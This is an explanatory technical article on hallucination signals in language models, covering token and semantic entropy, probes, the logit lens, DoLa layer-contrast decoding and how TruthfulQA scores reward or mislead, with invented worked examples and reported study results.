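# Do hallucination signals complement each other? Token entropy, layer contrast and hybrid decoding in language models

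## What is a hallucination signal, and what would make two of them complementary?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers call its fluent but false statements hallucinations. At each step, the model computes internal vectors and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next word. A hallucination signal is a quantity computed from these vectors or probabilities that tends to be higher (or lower) when the text is wrong. One such signal, token entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Other signals compare predictions from different layers of the network, or come from a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal vectors to predict whether an answer is wrong.

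Some methods use such a signal to help choose the model's words, without retraining it. A hybrid decoder uses two or more signals this way. Papers often call their signals complementary, but the word covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, or layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors with 1,600 entries each, and 48 layers.

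Each block has two parts. The attention part lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites its input: each computes an update and adds it on. Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, writes the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as follows (leaving out the normalisation steps):

$$u_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(u_\ell)$$

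The running total $h_\ell$ is the residual stream. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token. The results $z = W h_L$ are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Decoding turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that this rule is only locally optimal, since it can miss a highly probable word that follows a less probable one. Greedy decoding is still widely used, and many factuality experiments rely on it because it gives the same answer every time.

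Ordinary decoding uses only the final layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed, in *interpreting GPT*, that one can apply the output matrix to the state after any layer and get a distribution that makes intuitive sense. This is the logit lens:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

A toy model with a two-number state and a three-word vocabulary shows the step. The prompt asks for the capital of Washington State, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0) for "Seattle", (0, 1) for "Olympia" and (0, 0) for "Spokane". Suppose the state after a middle layer is (2, 1). The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into 67% for Seattle, 24% for Olympia and 9% for Spokane. The remaining layers add (0, 2) to the state. The final logits are 2, 3 and 0, so Olympia now has 71% and greedy decoding picks it. The numbers are invented, but the Seattle and Olympia example comes from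 *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which presents a decoder that favours tokens whose probability rises late in the network.

Real read-outs are messier. For example, when GPT-2 processed a text containing "model with 175 billion", the top prediction after the number was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the final layer. The lens probably works largely because the additive updates tend to keep all layers in the same coordinate system. But Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features can drift between layers even where the output looks sensible. Yang, Gong and colleagues, in *TriLens* (2026), also apply the model's final normalisation before the output matrix, while Sun leaves it out, so two papers may report different distributions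 for the same layer of the same model.

### Which errors, and what it means to detect them

A model makes a factual error if it answers "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first walked on the Moon. It makes a faithfulness error if an article reports a 5% rise in a firm's revenue and the model's summary reports a fall, regardless of what the firm actually earned. Both examples come from Sun. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and counts conflicts with the user's instructions or with the model's own earlier text as unfaithful. A reader can detect an unfaithful summary by comparing it with its source. When a model answers a question asked without a source text, there is nothing to compare the answer with, so unless someone looks it up, the only evidence of a factual error is the model's own computation. The discussion below therefore focuses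 mainly on factual errors.

Researchers usually grade a detector of such errors by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy, which measures how far several sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.115 on wrong answers and 0.060 on right ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that its AUROC was only 0.58. Probes on the same benchmark reached 0.77 to 0.92.

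*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC because it requires no threshold and is robust when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, or the reverse. But two signals with the same AUROC may single out the same wrong answers or entirely different ones, so AUROC alone can't show whether they complement each other.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that the signal can be used to correct the error. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a probe of LLaMA-7B's internal states classified TruthfulQA answers 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered the questions. By shifting the output of selected attention heads in directions associated with true statements, they raised the truthfulness of a related model, Alpaca, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

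Later attempts have been less successful. Roy and colleagues trained probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, then pushed each model's residual stream along the direction its probe found. They tried six strengths per model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single wrong answer. They intervened at only one layer and one position, and their probes were mediocre, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so the result is stronger evidence against this kind of steering than against steering in general.

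*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows that a signal can be a perfect detector and still fail to reduce fabrication. In Gemma 2-2B-it, a probe separated questions about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on. The difference between the model's average states for the two kinds of question was also a perfect detector, but adding it to the model's states made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. A second detection direction, which the researchers built from the output matrix, cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. The target behaviour was refusing to answer, which is easier to define than finding the right answer and perhaps easier to bring about.

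One explanation is that a readable signal may accompany an error without causing it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a corrupted value that a probe had learned to recognise. The probe's firing rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion.

Steering alters a model's hidden states, while a decoder such as DoLa changes only the scores of the candidate tokens, so the failures of steering do not directly apply to it. However, such a decoder can correct an error only if a better token is among the candidates and the new scores rank that token first.

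### Three meanings of "complementary"

The weakest useful claim of complementarity is that a second signal adds information, meaning that it helps predict errors when the first is already known. Yang and colleagues use "complementary" in this sense. They measured entropy through the logit lens at three places in every layer and found that a detector using all three did better than one using fewer. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the signals could reduce hallucinations during generation.

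A different claim is that the two signals catch different errors. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the sampled answers mean the same thing. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), this happened for 39% of the hallucinated queries on one dataset and 99% on another. When semantic entropy was zero, uncertainty computed from token probabilities was still typically higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of seven datasets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise pairs entropy with a probe to deal with confidently wrong answers, though it tests only short answers from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

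A signal that catches errors another misses does not necessarily add information. If two signals each flag a random half of all answers, each will catch errors that the other misses, but neither helps predict which answers are wrong. A second signal can also add information without catching any new errors, by identifying correct answers that the first flagged by mistake.

The hardest claim to establish is that a decoder using both signals makes fewer errors than one using either alone. Someone building a hybrid decoder wants to know whether this is true, and showing that the two signals together carry more information than either alone does not prove it.

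Suppose a model gives 100 one-word answers and 40 are wrong. Token entropy flags 20 of the wrong answers, a probe flags the other 20, and neither flags any right answers. Each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75. Together they flag every error, and the AUROC rises to 1. The probe adds about 0.65 bits of conditional mutual information, which is the average amount it reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong when the entropy flag is already known.

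Suppose a decoder replaces every flagged word with the model's second most probable word. In the errors that entropy flags, the model had split its probability between two words and the second is correct, so the decoder repairs all 20. In the errors that only the probe flags, the model has learned a misconception from its training text, and its second most probable word is also wrong. A decoder using both signals therefore leaves 20 errors, the same number as a decoder using entropy alone.

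The probe would still be useful to a system that can decline to answer, because the system could withhold those 20 wrong words. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how one scores a refusal.

### What the TruthfulQA scores reward

Many papers on factuality decoders report gains on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380. The benchmark therefore leans heavily towards falsehoods common in training text, and a method's score may be a poor guide to its errors on obscure facts.

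The test has two versions. In the multiple-choice version, the researcher computes the probability that the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers. In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer and a judge, usually a fine-tuned GPT-3, rates it. The GPT-3 judge matched human verdicts on truth 90–96% of the time in the original tests.

| Measure | What it counts | What raises it |
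|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Questions on which the best true answer outscores every false one | Putting one true answer on top |
| MC2 | Share of probability on the true answers, out of all reference answers | Moving probability to true answers; sometimes just sharpening the scores |
| MC3 | Share of true answers that outscore every false one, averaged over questions | Ranking many true answers above the strongest falsehood |
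| Percent true | Written answers that assert nothing false | Accuracy, but also refusing or saying something irrelevant |
| Percent informative | Written answers that address the question | Committing to an answer, true or false |
| True × informative | The two percentages multiplied, or the share of answers that are both | Answering the question truthfully |
| Rejection rate | Answers such as "I have no comment" | Refusing |

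Suppose the normalised probabilities are 0.40 for the best true answer, 0.05 for another true one, and 0.30 and 0.25 for two false ones. The question scores 1 on MC1, 0.45 on MC2 and 0.5 on MC3. If a decoder doubles every log-probability, the answers keep their order, so MC1 and MC3 don't change, but MC2 rises to 0.52. This matters in practice, as Sun multiplied one method's scores by 300 before computing MC2, and found that DoLa raised the MC2 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.59 to 0.68 while its MC1 fell from 0.41 to 0.38.

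Definitions of MC2 and MC3 vary between papers. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes MC2 as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones, and MC3 as the proportion on which every true answer scores higher than every false one. Under these definitions, the example above would score 0 on both.

The multiple-choice version also has a known flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the benchmark's makers, introduced a version with one true and one false answer and found that models performed very similarly on both versions. The flaw matters most when a model sees all the options side by side and can pick the odd one out. Decoding studies that score each answer separately, as the original method prescribes,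 are less affected.

In the open-ended version, refusals can inflate the truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as true, so a model that always gave that answer would be scored as perfectly truthful. In Chuang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-33B, DoLa lowered the share of true answers from 62.5% to 56.4%. The model gave more false answers, and by that measure alone the method would look harmful. But refusals also fell, from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%.

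The size of that gain depends on how the percentages of true and informative answers are combined. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) multiplies them, so that 80% true and 90% informative give 72%. Chuang and colleagues' combined figures are not such products and appear to count the answers that are both true and informative. Multiplying their percentages would give 43.1% without DoLa and 52.1% with it, a gain of 9 points rather than the 17.4 they report.

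## What does token entropy measure, and which errors does it miss?

Token entropy puts the spread of a model's next-token probabilities into a single number. If $p(v)$ is the final-layer probability of token $v$ at one step, the entropy of that step is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. For GPT-2, the maximum is about 15.6 bits, when all 50,257 tokens are equally likely.

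Here are two invented distributions for the word after "The capital of Australia is":

| | Peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | 0.38 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Effective number of words | 1.3 | 2.9 |

In the peaked case, the entropy is 0.94 × 0.09 + 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.38. The last row is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty.

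A model that has learned the common mistake that Sydney is Australia's capital might instead give Sydney a probability of 0.94 and Canberra 0.04. The answer is wrong, but the entropy is still 0.38 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which words they belong to, so no entropy threshold can separate this confident error from the correct answer.

Entropy can also be high when all the likely answers are correct. A model asked to name a prime number below 10 might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is 2 bits, more than in the flat example, and every answer is right. Ordinary prose has many such points, since a sentence about Canberra can continue in dozens of true ways.

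Wang and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove, such as the free choice among four primes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, and it is the better sign of an error. They split the variance of a hidden state $h_t$ in this way, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

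$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the variation that remains when the parameters are fixed, and the epistemic part is how far the average state moves when the parameters change. A trained model has only one setting of its parameters, so the epistemic part can't be measured from a single run. Wang and colleagues argue that sampling noise builds up from token to token and overwhelms the epistemic part. They call their derivation heuristic, but it fits their failed experiment, in which a score computed from the hidden states of one answer detected errors with an AUROC of only about 0.57.

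### From one token to the whole answer

Most answers have several tokens. The log-likelihood of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model actually produced:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is calculated from the probabilities of all the tokens the model could choose, while log-likelihood uses only the probabilities of the tokens it chose. If a decoder samples "Sydney" from the peaked distribution above, the entropy is still 0.38 bits. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.04, so its negative log-probability is 4.6 bits, which reveals the error that entropy misses.

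Long answers have lower likelihoods because they contain more tokens, so researchers often divide the log-likelihood by the token count. They also average the negative log-likelihood over several sampled answers to estimate predictive entropy, which is the entropy over whole answers. Length-normalised entropy combines the two steps.

All these scores treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes that problem. The researcher samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning using a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and computes the entropy over the groups. The simplest version uses each group's share of the answers as its probability.

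Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "The city of Canberra" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0. Semantic entropy would be 1 bit if five samples meant Canberra and five meant Sydney, but it would be 0 again if all ten wrongly meant Sydney. It therefore avoids false alarms caused by varied wording but still misses confident errors.

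Wang and colleagues compared the scores on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and four question sets, sampling ten answers per question. Averaged over the question sets, length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.66, depending on the model, and semantic entropy had 0.75 to 0.77. The gap was widest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where length-normalised entropy scored 0.47 for Llama-2-7B, slightly worse than guessing, and semantic entropy reached 0.84. They did not test the entropy of a single token.

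Semantic entropy can be computed only after the model has written several complete answers, so it can help to accept or reject an answer but cannot help a decoder choose the next token. Most decoders that use entropy therefore rely on the weaker token-level version.

### Which causes of error show up as uncertainty

Wang and colleagues argue that a large share of hallucinations is linked to uncertainty, namely those caused by missing knowledge or reasoning ability, too much randomness in generation, or neglect of the source text. They distinguish these from errors that occur because the model learned something false or outdated. Such errors can occur at low uncertainty, and fixing them typically requires editing or retraining the model. Wang and colleagues did not sort the errors in their own experiments by cause, so they did not measure this split.

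| Cause | Likely distribution | Should token entropy flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Spread over plausible guesses | Yes, unless one guess dominates |
| Sampling noise | Mostly on the right word | Only weakly |
| Unfaithful generation | Split between the source and the model's memory, or dominated by memory | Sometimes |
| Wrong knowledge | Peaked on the wrong word | No |

The table's entries are more tentative than their grouping because a model can lack knowledge and still have low entropy. For example, a model with no record of an obscure Australian's birthplace may give Sydney a probability of 80%, because many Australians come from there. Entropy can also miss unfaithful summaries. It rises if the source text and the model's memory favor different words about equally, but stays low if memory has much more influence.

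Greedy decoding rules out errors caused by sampling noise. When a decoder does sample, the results depend on the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Wang and colleagues found that scores based on the spread of sampled answers worked best at temperatures of about 0.5 to 1. Their own score, effective rank, measures how many independent directions the hidden states of the sampled answers span. On Mistral-7B, its best average AUROC was 0.78 in that temperature range, compared with 0.68 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.64 at 2.

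Although effective rank uses hidden states, its AUROC was on average less than 0.01 higher than that of semantic entropy. Both scores measure disagreement among sampled answers, so they are likely to miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

Entropy scores should do worst when a model has learned something false, and results on two benchmarks fit that expectation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while *The Confidence Manifold* reported 0.58 for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The two studies used different models and grading, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

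### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors have causes other than false beliefs. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looks for cases in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly under another prompt.

They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set built from real search queries, and had each model answer every question six times, once greedily and five times by sampling. They kept the questions that the model got right all six times and asked them again after a preamble, and some of the answers were now wrong. In one version of the preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students take a hard test that they only need to pass.

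They measured how certain the model was of these wrong answers using the probability of the first answer token, the probability gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow a user's requests), plus Gemma-2-27B. Certainty in wrong answers was about the same in Gemma-2-27B as in Gemma-2-9B, or slightly higher. Instruction tuning increased it. With the child preamble, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 in about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors, and at least 0.9 in about 20% of the tuned version's.

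The difference between those two numbers matters because "certain" here does not always mean low token entropy. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is at least 1 bit, which is too high for a confident prediction. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is at most about 2 bits when the remaining probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, and about 0.5 bits when one other token holds all of it. The result for the tuned Mistral model is therefore better evidence of low-entropy errors than the 10–40% range.

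These errors also recur too often to be noise. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by first-token probability and found that, of all the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either preamble, 18–36% did so under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 3–13%.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same researchers, sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain. If the model has the knowledge, the study calls a confident error "certainty misalignment" and an unsure one "hesitation". If the model lacks the knowledge, a confident error is an "uninformed guess" and an unsure one is "informed hedging".

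A model again counted as knowing an answer if it gave it six times out of six. New preambles, including some that asked for accuracy, then led the models to miss 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew and 7–14% of the Natural Questions ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

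Six right answers are only a proxy for knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues tested the proxy by shifting the output of 48 attention heads from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA, this steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports their division between known and unknown questions. The result also shows that steering can repair some errors, although Roy and colleagues' single-layer version never did.

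Between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions were high-certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. For the base Mistral model on Natural Questions, the share was 40% when measured by first-token probability and 20% when measured by semantic entropy. Sampling several answers therefore exposed some errors that looked certain from the first token.

This range covers only errors on questions the model can answer correctly, so it is not the share of all errors that entropy misses. Those errors came to only 3–4% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B, while the model never gave the right answer to 31% of the TriviaQA questions. The range does not show how often the model is certain when it lacks the answer. The researchers also provoked the errors with chosen preambles, and errors in ordinary use may differ.

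### How mitigation methods fared on confident errors

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues tried withholding answers when the model's certainty was low. They measured certainty by first-token probability, predictive entropy and the variety among sampled answers. All three measures missed a notable share of the errors, and variety performed worst. A stricter threshold would stop more errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, since models are often unsure of those too.

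*HACK* introduces a measure for this, the CM-Score. It is the share of certainty-misaligned errors that a method successfully mitigates:

$$\text{CM-Score} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$C$ is the set of high-certainty errors on known questions, and $M$ is the set of errors the method mitigates. In the strict version, an error belongs to $C$ only if it counts as certain under all three certainty measures. Simhi and colleagues averaged the results over six models on Natural Questions.

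Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its own answer, did worst. Withholding answers based on predictive entropy or on how much the sampled answers varied came next. These two methods did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. A probe of the residual stream at the 15th layer did better and lost little on confident errors. The same kind of probe did best when trained on extra examples of confident errors, which made up 65% of its training set. It beat the other methods by 1–5%.

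The certainty-based methods did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers selected errors that look certain by probability and semantic entropy, then tried to detect them with similar measures. The probe's result is more informative because it suggests that the hidden states contain evidence of errors that is missing from certainty scores. But the researchers also trained the probe on labelled errors, while the certainty methods only needed a threshold.

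### What remains when models can say "I don't know"

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will make fewer errors, but those it still makes may be harder to detect. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked factual questions in the original wording and in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings, and sorted the questions that the model got wrong in the original wording.

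An error counted as a semantic illusion if any variant produced the right answer, as expressed uncertainty if none did and the model admitted uncertainty at least once, and as a confabulation if the model asserted a wrong answer every time. This is a looser test of knowledge than the one in *HACK*, since one right answer is enough. In the typical semantic illusion, 13–17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer.

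They sorted the errors twice, first with instructions that only asked for an answer and then with an added instruction that allowed "I don't know". The table also gives the average share of errors missed by seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty, but plain token entropy is not one of the seven.

| | Answer only | "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations, share of errors | 36% | 4% |
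| Semantic illusions, share of errors | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty, share of errors | 2% | 32% |
| Confabulations missed | 34% | 50% |
| Semantic illusions missed | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty missed | 23% | 31% |

The detectors worked from the original question in both columns, so the extra instruction changed only the labels. With that instruction, the model expressed uncertainty in most cases where it had confabulated, and the detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained. This suggests that the detectors partly duplicate the model's own "I don't know" and add less once the model has had a chance to decline. However, the individual detectors varied widely, and the 50% is based on a small number of errors.

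Kim and colleagues argue that as models express uncertainty more often, their remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which give signals from the model's output the least to detect. They call an error confident when the model does not hedge in words, but token entropy can still be high in such cases. They did not test whether the remaining errors become mostly confident across successive generations of models.

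Their own results also support the argument less strongly than the 50% figure implies. Semantic illusions make up 94% of the errors outside the expressed-uncertainty group, and the detectors missed these no more often than before. Weighted by group size, the overall miss rate rises only from about 35% to 37%. This may understate the change, though, because a question counts as a semantic illusion after a single right answer, even if the model would decline to answer it when given the option.

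An example shows how declining to answer could weaken entropy as a signal. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and entropy is high for 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Flagging the high-entropy answers as errors gives an AUROC of 0.79 and misses 10 of the 40 errors.

The model then learns to decline 80% of the questions on which its entropy is high. It now gives 68 answers, 52 right and 16 wrong. The error rate has fallen from 40% to 24%, but all 10 low-entropy errors remain and are now most of the errors. The AUROC falls to 0.67 even though the entropy of each remaining answer is unchanged. A decoder that intervenes only where entropy is high could repair at most 6 of the 16 errors.

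## What does layer contrast measure, and how well does it work?

Token entropy depends only on the final layer's probabilities. Layer contrast also uses probabilities computed from an earlier layer with the logit lens, so it can distinguish between two words with similar final-layer probabilities. It favours a word that became likely only near the end of the network over one that was already likely halfway through.

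DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) made this comparison a standard way to reduce factual errors. Chuang and colleagues developed it in 2023 on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. It worked well on those models, but later researchers have found little or no gain on most others.

### How DoLa chooses a token

At each step, DoLa reads a next-token distribution $p_\ell$ from every layer in a set of candidates. It then picks the layer $\ell^*$ whose distribution differs most from the final one, $p_L$. It measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $r = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_L + p_\ell)$:

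$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_L, p_\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_L(v)\log_2\frac{p_L(v)}{r(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_\ell(v)\log_2\frac{p_\ell(v)}{r(v)}$$

The divergence is 0 bits when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when no word has a nonzero probability in both. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that if a layer's prediction is far from the final one, later layers must change it a lot and are more likely to add factual knowledge.

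DoLa then scores each token by how much its probability has grown since layer $\ell^*$:

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{p_L(v)}{p_{\ell^*}(v)} & \text{if } p_L(v) \ge \alpha \max_w p_L(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition on the right is the plausibility filter. With the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a token remains a candidate only if the final layer gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

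Here is an invented example for the capital of Washington State. The remaining probability is spread thinly over other words.

| | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.90 |
| the | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |

The filter removes "the" because its probability is below the threshold of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Without the filter, "the" would have scored highest, because its probability grew twentyfold. Of the two remaining words, Olympia has a probability of 8 / 8.9, or about 0.90. Greedy decoding would have chosen Seattle.

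If we treat all other words as one, the two layers in the table diverge by about 0.19 bits. A later layer that gave Seattle 0.46 and Olympia 0.36 would have a divergence close to zero, so DoLa would not choose it for the contrast.

The filter also protects easy predictions. When a model gives a word high probability from the middle layers on, that probability hardly grows, and without the filter an unlikely token could score higher. But the filter also prevents DoLa from correcting a confident error at the step where the model makes it. If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so DoLa has to choose the same token as greedy decoding.

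DoLa's last component is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. The full method made decoding 1–8% slower in their tests.

To choose the candidate layers, Chuang and colleagues split each model's layers into two to four ranges, kept the even-numbered layers and used validation questions to select a range. The highest range worked best for TruthfulQA on all four LLaMA models. The lowest worked best for FACTOR, where a model has to pick the true continuation of a passage over false ones. They attribute the difference to the many words in FACTOR's long continuations that state no fact.

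### The assumption that knowledge enters late

DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters a prediction late in the network. Earlier research had found that lower layers hold more information about grammar and higher layers more about meaning. In the Washington example, Seattle is a plausible kind of word from the early layers on, but Olympia becomes likely only once later layers add information about state capitals.

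Chuang and colleagues looked for predictions that still change in the late layers of LLaMA-7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers. They then ran the model on news text with names marked by annotators. The layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's was layer 20 or higher (out of 32) for 59% of the name tokens, compared with 22% of the others.

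This is good evidence that LLaMA-7B's predictions of names change late, but not necessarily towards the truth. For DoLa to correct an error, the false word must already be likely in the early layer, and the true word must gain most of its probability afterwards and pass the filter. If the true word becomes likely before the false one, the contrast does harm. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and between the early and final layers the probability of Paris rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and that of Lyon from 0.005 to 0.10. Greedy decoding answers Paris, but DoLa answers Lyon, because Lyon passes the filter and its ratio of final to early probability is 20, against 1.2 for Paris.

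In real models, the true answer sometimes leads in earlier layers but loses in the final one. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) describes a TruthfulQA question on which the true answer led in Qwen3-14B up to layer 39, then lost to a false answer, "21 years old", in the final layer. Ranade argues from cases like this that middle layers are neither uniformly more nor uniformly less truthful than the final layer.

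### The original results on LLaMA

Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. DoLa raised their MC2 scores on TruthfulQA from 41–50% to 62–65%. MC1 rose from 25.6% to 32.2% on the smallest model but changed by about a point or less on the others, including a slight fall at 33 billion. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR and by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which requires multi-step reasoning about facts.

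When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. The 33-billion-parameter model improved because it refused far less often. Fewer refusals can't explain the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement, because it had refused only 2.9% of the questions to begin with and its share of true answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

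The gains extended to one model outside the LLaMA family, MPT-7B, whose share of true and informative answers rose from 26.6% to 46.0%. But on GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on FACTOR's news passages fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model stores too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ in useful ways.

The benefit of choosing a new layer at every step is less clear. A simpler version of DoLa, which always used the same early layer, beat the full method in most TruthfulQA and FACTOR comparisons but lost in most reasoning comparisons. The researchers chose that layer using validation questions. Choosing a layer at random improved FACTOR scores on the 7-billion-parameter model and lowered them on the three larger ones.

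### A scoring flaw

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-examined DoLa in *Steering off Course* and found that part of its apparent success on TruthfulQA came from how Chuang and colleagues computed the multiple-choice scores.

The usual score for a reference answer is its log-likelihood, which can only fall or stay the same with each extra token. For the multiple-choice questions, Chuang and colleagues instead added up the log-ratios $s(v)$ without applying the softmax. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were all positive, so each extra token raises the total. An answer with three tokens that score 2 each totals 6, while an answer with five tokens that score 1.5 each totals 7.5 and ranks higher. This preference for longer answers helps on questions where the true answer is the longest.

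Chuang and colleagues had disclosed in an appendix that they left out the softmax because this gave better results. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score under DoLa falls from 0.64 to 0.52. It scores 0.41 without DoLa, so about half of the gain disappears. MC1 hardly changes.

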